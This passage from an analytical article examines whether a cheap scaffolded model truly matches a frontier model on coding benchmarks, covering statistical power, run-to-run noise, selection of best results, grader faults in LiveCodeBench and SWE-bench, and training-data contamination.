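A large p-value is poor evidence of a tie. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6-Terra both have p = 0.88 when compared with Fable 5, so neither differs significantly from it. But the data are consistent with Terra being almost six points worse than Fable 5, and with Qwen3.8-27B being at most about one point worse. A buyer willing to accept a score up to two points lower could choose Qwen3.8-27B based on the uncorrected bound, but would have to reject Terra.

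For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, p = 0.56 looks like no evidence at all, partly because the preprint corrects for multiple tests. It uses Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of five p-values by five, the next by four, and so on. This p-value is the second smallest, so it was about 0.14 before the correction, which is still too high to show that the cheap setup is better.

The evidence that the cheap setup is no worse is quite strong. With a lower bound of −0.1, the data are hard to reconcile with a deficit of more than 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues did not correct this bound for the five comparisons, but correcting it would give about −1.2, which is still within a two-point margin. Leaving out the runs in which Fable 5 returned no program cuts the lead to 0.9 points and should put the uncorrected bound near −2.

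Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H probably does about as well as a single call to Fable 5 on hard contest problems, and may do better. The preprint also gives a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ for this pair, but it refers to the difference in cost, so it isn't evidence of higher accuracy.

### How many problems would settle it

Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a test at the 5% level would detect a real gap of the stated size four times out of five. For a paired comparison, the number of problems required is

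N = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

where δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one problem, and 2.80 is the sum of the normal-curve values for 5% significance (1.96) and 80% power (0.84).

If we assume that the two setups disagree on 10% of problems when each gets one run, the variance σ² is about 0.10, and testing for a gap of 2.6 points requires roughly 1,150 problems. At 5% disagreement the number falls to about 570, and at 15% it rises to about 1,730. If the setups were not compared on the same problems, each would need about 1,760 of its own. Vals AI, a company that tests models, counts over 1,000 problems in the sixth release of the benchmark from Jain and colleagues. That total includes easy and medium problems, so there may be too few hard ones for a test in which each setup gets one run per problem.

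Repeated passes help more in a paired comparison than they did with Fable 5's score alone, because pairing removes much of the error from the choice of problems and run-to-run noise makes up more of what is left. With 100 problems and five passes, the preprint's lower bound implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for the paired difference. To detect a true gap of 2.6 points with 80% power, the standard error would have to be 2.6 / 2.80, or 0.93 points, which takes about 300 problems with five passes each. If the true gap is only one point, it takes about 2,000 problems.

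This calculation describes how sensitive the benchmark is, and a gap below its threshold could still be real. In an example from Kotawala, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The gap was significant at the usual 0.05 cutoff by one standard test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054). The benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap that size with 80% power.

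### Noise in tests of coding agents

An agent that works on a repository makes many decisions in sequence, so small differences can accumulate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts in total. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Runs differed even at temperature zero, because the software and hardware that serve the model introduce small numerical differences.

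In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for a class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement, if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. By the same formula, three runs would be enough to detect a 2.6-point gap on LCB-100, where the scores of the two headline setups vary less. Gao and colleagues did five runs, which is more than most papers do. But these calculations, like Gao and colleagues' ± figures, apply only to a fixed set of problems.

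In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used the opposite design, with many runs on a single problem. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the range of the six averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A larger model had a clearly higher average, but the smaller model still won 28% of comparisons between single runs.

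Noise also varies by model. *EvoWeb* reports that Fable 5's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, while two other Anthropic models had about 0.025. A tester therefore can't safely use one model's error bar for another, and an estimate from three runs is rough.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues attribute about 65% of the variation in whether a run succeeded to what they call task-by-run variation, about twice the share explained by the task itself. Each combination of task and setup was attempted only once, so the 65% includes both luck and the effect of some tasks suiting one model or scaffold better than another. Only repeated attempts could separate the two.

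Computing resources can also shift a score. In *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations*, ZenML (2026) describes how Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six resource allocations. The setup with the most resources scored six points higher than the one with the least (p < 0.01, according to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*). Extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

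More passes won't reveal an error caused by differences in computing resources, since every pass runs with the same resources. This error matters most when one side's score comes from someone else's leaderboard. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its time, memory and processor allocations for version 4.0, and now gives agents eight hours per task so that frontier models rarely run out of time. GVS5H is less exposed because its models write contest programs without access to a command line. But GVS5H reports that routing requests among providers was its main source of run-to-run noise, and it used one fixed provider or server per model for the main results.

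### The best of several setups

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because luck helped put it on top. If three setups are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. With ten setups, it will be about 2.3 points too high.

Gao and colleagues tested eleven models, five of them with the current scaffold, and their headline result is the best of those five. The top three of the five scored 93.0%, 92.4% and 92.0%, so a new set of problems could easily produce a different winner. These three lead Fable 5 by an average of 2.1 points, which is a slightly safer estimate than the best model's lead of 2.6. The average score of all five is 89.3%, a little below Fable 5.

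Holm's correction accounts for the five comparisons with Fable 5, but not for the other setups and benchmarks a research group may try. The preprint covers two versions of the scaffold, two output caps, and reasoning both on and off. The second version of the scaffold allows ten rounds instead of four and adds the public-test check. If results on these 100 problems guided those changes, the scaffold is partly fitted to them, and new problems would be a fairer test. Gao and colleagues also tried maths and general knowledge benchmarks, but dropped them because the scores were near perfect.

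They deserve credit for publishing the failures, including a model that lost eight points with the scaffold, because readers can then see which results the headline one was picked from. Readers often don't get this information. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies privately tested dozens of variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about a less visible form of this, in which a tester runs the same system several times and picks the best run after seeing the results. A reader should look for the number of models, settings and runs behind a score, and discount a small lead if any of these is missing.

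### Scores near the ceiling

Two models can also tie because the test is too easy for both. Vals AI no longer runs LiveCodeBench on new models because scores have saturated, with the top ten within 2.7 points of each other on 1 September 2026. On Vals AI's version of the full benchmark, Fable 5 scored 89.8% and Qwen3.8-27B 84.0%, a gap of about six points. In the single calls on LCB-100, which has only hard problems, the gap was almost 24 points. Settings differ between the two tests, and Qwen3.8-27B lost some points on LCB-100 by hitting the output cap, but that explains only part of the increase.

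SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a cleaner example because the easy and hard tasks come from the same runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the 642 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the 51 tasks in the Hard split, Astra solved 46 (90.2%) and Gemini solved 30 (58.8%). Dan and colleagues describe the two as tied on the other 591. Astra's 16 extra Hard tasks make a difference of 31 points on that split but only 2.5 points on the full set, so the overall scores barely reflect the large gap on hard tasks.

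The 31-point gap on the Hard split is too large to put down to sampling error alone, but its exact size is uncertain. With 51 tasks, Gemini's score has a standard error of about seven points. Dan and colleagues also chose the tasks partly by whether at least two of five model families failed them, which can make the models used for the selection look worse than they are. Speed may also matter, since 78 of Gemini's runs over the full set reached the 50-minute limit and 13 of those failed.

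LCB-100 is a hard subset, but both setups score near its maximum. Fable 5 fails fewer than ten problems per pass on average, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H fails seven. The tie shows that both can solve most problems of this difficulty, but it is little evidence of how they compare on harder ones, where a better model could have a larger lead.

Newer benchmarks suggest how much a harder test can change the picture. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives scores for eight models on the old and new versions of its benchmark of repository work. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both, with 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, and the other seven models all fell further behind it:

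| Model | Points behind Opus 5.5, version 1.1 | Points behind Opus 5.5, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| SWE-2 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | 19.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10.7 | 26.2 |

GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 were 3.3 points apart on the old version and 18.9 apart on the new one. The old version was far from saturated, so a ceiling effect can't fully explain the difference. The new tasks require larger changes, and Cognition made the grading stricter, with 43% more criteria that reduce a solution's score to zero if it fails them. The wider gaps may come from either change. Still, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is one of the three cheap models that, with GVS5H, scored slightly above Fable 5 on LCB-100, that result doesn't establish that the scaffold would close a 26-point gap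 on repository work.

A ranking can also change with the type of work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which can hide opposite strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on its software engineering part. A top place on the index doesn't guarantee good practical work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

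In an earlier round of that test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But the round had just 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so each task was worth about nine points, and the tie could easily hide a real difference.

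## Whether the grader marks answers correctly

Statistical tests take every pass and fail as given, but graders make mistakes. They can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose a setup really solves a share p of the problems, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct answers and accepts a share w of its wrong ones. The reported score is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Grading errors can make two setups look more alike even when the error rates are the same for both. If the grader rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − w. With r at 5% and w at 10%, setups that really solve 90% and 80% of the problems score 86.5% and 78%. The better setup still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5.

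A grader that makes more mistakes on one setup's answers than on another's can create a gap between two equally good setups. If both solve 90% of the problems, and the grader rejects 3% of the correct answers from only one of them, that one scores 2.7 points lower. This is slightly more than the 2.6-point lead reported for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H over Fable 5.

### Two faults in LiveCodeBench

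Gao and colleagues describe two faults in LiveCodeBench's grading. One affects how programs receive their input. LiveCodeBench runs each program inside the grader's own process, with an imitation of the input stream, whereas a contest judge would start each program as a separate process. The imitation worked for most ways of reading input in Python, but a program that read raw bytes one line at a time, with `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, got the first line again on every call.

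Suppose a problem gives the number 3 on the first line and the numbers 5, 8 and 2 on the second, and asks for the sum of the second line. If the grader supplies the first line every time a program reads a line, a correct program receives "3" twice and prints 3 instead of 15, so the grader marks it wrong.

Programs that read all the raw bytes at once worked normally. That method is common, so the bug was easy to miss. Of the 5,425 programs in the main experiment, 371 used the method that failed. The grader rejected 86% of those and 18% of the others. Fable 5 never used the failing method, and the bug hurt the two GPT-5.6 models most.

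The bug also meant that the scaffold's manager could receive a passing result for a program that the grader then failed, because GVS5H runs the public tests in a separate process, where these programs work properly.

The other fault is in the answer keys. LiveCodeBench requires a program's output to match one stored answer exactly, but four of the LCB-100 problems have more than one valid answer. Three ask for any construction that meets certain conditions, and the fourth asks for a decimal number, for which the contest allowed a relative error of one in a million. Gao and colleagues judged these four by the contests' rules. For one problem, their checker tests that the submitted numbers satisfy every constraint and add up to the same total as the stored answer.

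This kind of fault was already known. LiveCodeBench's errata list names other problems with several valid answers, a few with faulty tests, and two interactive ones. No model can solve the interactive problems, because they require a program to exchange messages with a judge that the benchmark doesn't provide, so they lower every score without favouring any model. Gao and colleagues count eleven multiple-answer problems on the list, but none is in LCB-100, so a tester who had removed every listed problem would still have had the four bad keys.

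The two corrections change the scores as follows. Fable 5 ran as a single call, and the other models ran with GVS5H:

| Model | Original grader, % | Input fix | Answer-key fix | Corrected, % | Lead over Fable 5, original | Lead over Fable 5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 90.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.4 | +2.6 | +3.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
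| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.4 | +5.4 | +2.6 | 92.4 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.6 | +1.4 | +3.0 | 92.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.6 | +12.6 | +2.8 | 88.0 | −14.8 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | +8.4 | +2.4 | 81.2 | −17.0 | −9.2 |

Under the original grader, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H and Fable 5 each succeeded in 437 of 500 runs. With the new answer keys, each gained 15 successes. The input fix added another 13 for the cheap setup and none for Fable 5, so the whole reported lead comes from 13 programs whose verdict changed when the grader passed them their input correctly.

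The correction also affects the claim that the cheap setup is no worse. With a tie and a similar standard error, the lower bound would have been about −2.7 points instead of the preprint's −0.1, and the cheap setup would have failed a test with a two-point margin.

Correcting the grader hardly changes the scaffold's measured effect on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. GVS5H raised the model's score by 8.6 points under the original grader and by 8.8 after both fixes. GPT-5.6-Terra's gain changed more, from 2.8 points to 7.2.

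### Corrections that can only raise scores

Both corrections look right. A program that fails only because the grader repeats the first line of input would work on a contest site or a buyer's computer, and the contests' own rules are the natural standard for problems with several valid answers. Gao and colleagues applied the fixes to every model, published the scores before and after each fix, and released the corrected grader. The input fix also helped GPT-5.6-Terra far more than their headline model. If they had wanted only to flatter their own result, they could have left out the original scores.

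The way they applied the corrections is more open to criticism. They re-ran a program only if the original grader had failed it and there was a known reason for a wrong verdict, so a setup's score could rise but not fall. They call this conservative, and it does avoid changing verdicts without cause, but it doesn't guard against scores that are too high.

The search for grader faults may also have been uneven. A program that passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones is a reason to check the grader, and only the runs with GVS5H produced public-test results. A fault that affected only single calls would therefore have been harder to notice.

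A broader check limits how much input handling could still affect the comparison. Gao and colleagues re-executed all 11,800 stored records and found 25 more programs that pass every hidden test when run in a separate process, but left them marked as failures. No combination of model and test condition had more than three of these programs, which is 0.6 points over 500 runs. Even if Fable 5 gained three passes and the cheap setup gained none, the cheap setup would still lead by 2.0 points.

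Rerunning a program on the same hidden tests can't expose a bug that those tests miss. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode's judge. The judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of the programs for hard ones.

If 40% of the accepted answers to LCB-100's 27 LeetCode problems were wrong, each of the two headline setups would lose about ten points. Equal losses would leave the gap between them unchanged. But if the error rate were ten percentage points higher for the cheap setup, say 45% against 35%, it would lose about 2.5 points more than the other setup, nearly erasing its lead. The 40% figure comes from older models and may be too high for current ones. Still, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more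 often, so stricter tests could well lower the cheap model's score more.

A fair check would be to submit both setups' accepted answers, or at least a random sample from each, to LeetCode's judge. This could lower scores as well as raise them, and would need no new model output.

### The same program in two graders

Other graders have had similar problems with coding style. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit NeMo-Skills also imitates the input stream, but its imitation did not let programs read raw bytes. The developer wasiahmad (2026) reported in *Prompting fix to improve LCB score for GPTOSS* that programs by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models often crashed there when they read the whole input at once as raw bytes. Programs that read input this way worked in the grader that Gao and colleagues started from.

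The fix was a new prompt that asks GPT-OSS to avoid this way of reading input. Another developer questioned whether it should be the default for every model, and the final version applies only when a tester selects it. The prompt may raise the score, but it doesn't fix the grader, and it gives one model an instruction that other models don't get. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.0% with the new prompt, but wasiahmad gave no score for the old one, so the effect of the change is unknown.

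A grader can make both types of error on one problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a LiveCodeBench problem with up to 100,000 numbers in the input. The grader failed an efficient program because it imported a library that the grader didn't have installed. It passed another program whose running time grows with the square of the input size and would exceed LeetCode's time limit.

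### Correct repairs that fail

Wrong verdicts are more likely on repository benchmarks. A bug usually has several good fixes, but developers wrote the hidden tests to check just one of them.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

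- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks for a program that draws diagrams to use Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A good solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked things that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
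- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't pick may include more. OpenAI calls the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If none of them could be passed legitimately, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Two setups that tied near 80% might therefore have solved almost every solvable task, or one might have passed some faulty tasks because it had memorized the original fix.

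OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

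The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. Automated audits may therefore underestimate how often a benchmark accepts incomplete work.

Dan and colleagues went further and repaired the benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro V2 they ran further audits, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89:

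| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grader or software environment decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away part of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
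| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first three faults, which make correct solutions fail, account for 403 of the 480 tasks. Only 56 had faults that mostly make a task too easy or let incomplete work pass. This roughly seven-to-one ratio may overstate how much more common wrong rejections are, because people usually notice a faulty test when a capable model fails it but not when a wrong answer passes.

The team repaired 66% of the benchmark's tasks, but that figure overstates how much of the benchmark was broken. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only grading files, in many cases so that the grader would run the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. The other 257 repaired tasks make up 35% of the benchmark, which is close to the figure from OpenAI's engineers.

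One task in the old version asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the solution has to use its folder name, and the test expects "Sample" where a reasonable program returns "Sample.app". The instructions didn't mention removing ".app". No setup had solved this task before, and all five that Dan and colleagues tried solved it once the instructions stated the rule.

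The old grader also failed when an agent had edited a sample file that the hidden tests needed to change. In one task, every correct solution has to edit such a file. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this fault before the repair and none afterward.

Dan and colleagues took some care not to make the tests easier. They never changed a test to agree with an instruction, and they removed most tasks whose tests were at fault. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went into the release only if that solution passed. The engineers also rejected the AI audits' findings on 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round, so a flag alone doesn't prove a fault.

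The best score on the repaired benchmark is 99.4%, and cheaper models such as GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 score 92.4% and 87.2%. On the old version, faulty grading would fail all of these models on many of the same tasks, which could make a cheap model's score look close to a frontier model's.

### Wrong repairs that pass

One SWE-bench task asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test removes the x and y values of the same points. An agent's solution passed it but crashed when only an x value was missing. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for more cases like this. They had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the agents' solutions and the project developers' fix. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

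The researchers found 26 tasks on SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. The new tests rejected 92 (15.7%) of the 584 agent solutions to these tasks that had previously passed. The researchers also found a bug in the code that reads the test logs. The code sometimes recorded the wrong text as a test's name, for instance when a log entry ran over two lines. This bug affected the records of 271 of the 500 tasks and had let 79 wrong solutions pass. Together, the two checks found 169 wrong solutions on Verified.

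The corrections changed 11 of 45 places on the December 2024 leaderboard. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven solutions and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Correction had the opposite effect for GVS5H, turning a tie into a lead. Grading errors can create or remove gaps of one to three points.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found another gap in the tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests on passing solutions from three agents, 7.8% failed on average. The agents' scores fell by different amounts:

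| Agent | Reported score, % | With all developer tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2 | 57.0 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 49.2 |

They also had a language model write tests to find differences in behaviour between each passing solution and the developers' fix, and these turned up in 29.6% of the solutions. Different behaviour can still be acceptable, so they inspected 77 of these solutions by hand. They judged 22 definitely wrong and 4 correct, and could not settle the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing solutions are definitely wrong, which inflates the scores by about six points.

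*SWE-ABS* (2026), a newer attempt to strengthen the tests, gives a higher figure. It added harder tests to 251 of the 500 Verified tasks and rejected 19.8% of the solutions that had passed (2,184 of 11,041). The agent in first place, which had scored 78.8%, dropped to fifth.

Part of the difference between 11% and 20% may come from how strict the tests are. A stricter test catches more bad solutions, but it can also reject a good one that handles a case the task doesn't specify differently from the developers' fix. Even people who studied the code couldn't tell whether the 51 undecided solutions were correct. In a close comparison, the rankings under two reasonable graders are therefore more informative than either score. If the cheap setup leads under one grader and trails under the other, the claim of a match depends on the choice of grader.

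### What to ask for

A preprint should name the exact version of the benchmark and the grader, and list every change its authors made to either. The name "SWE-Bench Pro" is no longer enough, because the original has 731 tasks, V2 has 642, and a separate repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified revises 102 tasks in another way. On LiveCodeBench, comparing the corrected 93.0% from GVS5H with another tester's score under the original grader gives the cheap setup a 5.6-point advantage.

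If the authors corrected the grader, they should also report the scores under the original one. Gao and colleagues did this, and without those scores readers couldn't have seen that the lead came from a single fix. Authors should also release every answer whose verdict changed. The headline comparison in GVS5H depends on thirteen short programs, which an experienced programmer could probably read in an afternoon.

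Dan and colleagues tested the grader by checking that, on every task, the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. These checks catch crude faults, but they would have missed LiveCodeBench's input bug unless a reference solution used the affected reading method. A better test is to run several versions of the same correct solution, each reading its input differently, and check that they all pass.

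Readers should also ask for a second score on a cleaned subset. For LCB-100, this subset could leave out the four problems with several valid answers, so that the result doesn't depend on new checkers. On SWE-Bench Pro, anyone with results for each task can leave out the 89 that Dan and colleagues removed and recalculate both scores in minutes. Another 474 tasks kept their original instructions and tests, so stored solutions to those can be regraded with the repaired grader without running the models again. Most of the remaining 168 now have different instructions, and the models need to attempt those again for a fair score.

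Someone other than the preprint's authors should choose which tasks to leave out, or the authors should choose them before seeing their results. When one setup leads by only two or three points on 100 problems, dropping a handful of disputed tasks can determine which setup scores higher.

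## Whether the model had seen the answers in training

A memorized program passes the hidden tests just as well as one that a model worked out for itself. Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or solutions were in a model's training data. It makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems, and it comes in degrees. The training data may have included:

- the text of a problem without its solution
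- the solution itself, such as an accepted contest program or the developers' own bug fix
- a paraphrase of either one, or the same program in another programming language
- closely similar tasks, such as older problems from the same series of contests

Training on similar tasks is the hardest case to judge. A model trained on thousands of old AtCoder problems may really be better at new ones, but that skill may be of little use to a buyer who doesn't need contest programs.

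### A small model that beat GPT-4

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, contaminated some models on purpose. They reworded HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and trained CodeLlama 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on the result. They also tried training it on translations into other programming languages:

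| Extra training for CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Test set translated into C | 48.2 |
| Test set translated into five languages | 67.1 |
| Test set reworded in Python | 81.1 |
| Original test set | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0%, so the small model matched it after training on translations and beat it by 14 points after training on reworded Python.

The usual check for contamination can miss reworded benchmark problems. Developers search their training data for long stretches of text that also occur in a benchmark. The GPT-3 paper looked for 13 matching words in a row, and the GPT-4 report for 50 matching characters. Light rewording is enough to avoid a match, such as changing "lay 16 eggs per day" to "produce 16 eggs each day". Yang and colleagues proposed a better check, which finds the training items closest in meaning to each test item and asks a strong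 model whether any of them is the same problem. They found that 8–18% of HumanEval overlapped with two public training sets. The overlap was 12.8% for CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. A cheap model trained on a larger model's output can therefore learn benchmark problems even if nobody copied the benchmark.

Accidental contamination probably has a smaller effect than training a model directly on a benchmark, but it has since been found in leading commercial models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

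### The date test

The date test counts only problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, because the model can't have trained on them. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date.

They also compared scores on problems from before and after that date. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023. GPT-4o's score fell sharply on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff in late 2023. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

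Harder problems in the later months are unlikely to explain the biggest drops, because GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral's large model did about equally well across the months. Small drops are harder to interpret because the LeetCode comparison had only about 40 problems in each two-month window, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. LeetCode solutions may have been more common in the training data of the time.

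Anyone who runs LiveCodeBench can apply the date test. The evaluation tool EvalScope, for instance, has settings for the first and last problem dates. When comparing two models, the first date has to come after both models' training cutoffs.

### The cutoffs in GVS5H

Gao and colleagues write that using the most recent problems in LiveCodeBench's sixth release "limits training-data contamination". They cite Jain and colleagues for this, but the date test depends on whether a problem came out after the model's training cutoff, and even the newest problems in the set may have come out before it.

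The sixth release ends in April 2025 and was still the latest public one in July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date. Every problem in LCB-100 therefore predates Fable 5's cutoff by at least nine months, so none passes the date test.

The same is true of most of Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists seven models, and a date test on this release would be valid only for Claude Opus 3, which has a cutoff of August 2023.

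The preprint gives no cutoffs for the Qwen3.8 models, the two GPT-5.6 models or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They were all released in 2026, so LCB-100 fails the test for them too under the release-date rule. One of them could have a cutoff before April 2025, but readers could rely on that only if its developer published the date.

Choosing recent problems probably helped a little, because solutions to a 2025 problem have had less time to spread across the web than solutions to a 2023 problem. But even the newest problem in LCB-100 had been public for about a year when these models came out, and the preprint doesn't rule out that some or all of them trained on it.

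### What memory does to each comparison

Suppose a model can reproduce the solutions to a share m of the problems and solves a share p of the rest. Its score is

m + (1 − m)p

If a model has memorized a fraction m of the problems and a scaffold raises its solve rate on the rest from p to q, the score goes up by (1 − m)(q − p). When the model has memorized half of the problems, a 20-point gain on the others raises the score by only 10 points. Contamination of this kind makes a scaffold look less useful than it is, so it doesn't explain the 8.8 points that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gained from GVS5H.

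This protection is only partial because it assumes that the model reproduces memorized solutions equally well with and without the scaffold. A model may have only partly memorized a solution, and extra calls give it more chances to reproduce it. This may have happened on the problem for which Qwen3.8-27B found a workable formulation in a single call but wrote a program only with GVS5H. If the formulation came from a published solution, the scaffold mostly helped the model use what it had memorized. The gain would still be real on this benchmark but might not occur on new problems.

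A comparison between two different models has no such protection. Take a cheap setup that solves 80% of new problems and a frontier model that solves 90%:

| Memorized by the cheap model, % | Memorized by the frontier model, % | Cheap setup's score, % | Frontier model's score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| 60 | 20 | 92 | 92 |
| 20 | 60 | 84 | 96 |

In this example, the gap between the models halves when both are equally contaminated, so two models can look nearly tied even though neither had an unfair advantage. If one is more contaminated than the other, the gap can disappear or widen.

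Either side could benefit more from having seen the answers. Larger models tend to memorize more text, which would favour the frontier model, but developers of small models may tune them more heavily on benchmark-like tasks. Jain and colleagues found that many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but much worse on LiveCodeBench. One with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Closed models did about equally well on both benchmarks. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the ones in GVS5H.

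If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved three of the 100 problems only because it had memorized them, its headline 2.6-point lead over Fable 5 would disappear. If Fable 5 instead solved three that way, the cheap setup's true lead would be about twice as large.

Contamination used to be concentrated on LeetCode, so as a rough check, a reader could use the released answers to compare the two setups separately on the 27 LeetCode problems and the 73 others. A lead that comes entirely from the LeetCode problems would be a warning sign of contamination, although that site's weaker hidden tests could also produce such a lead.

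Output length is another hint. In single calls, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote about 58,000 tokens per problem on average, which doesn't look like a model reproducing memorized programs. But a model can have learned the key idea in training and still use many tokens to work out the details. Readers could also search the transcripts for places where a model names the contest or refers to a known solution. This would work less well for Fable 5, which ran with a setting that shows only summaries of its reasoning.

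### Asking a model for the fix

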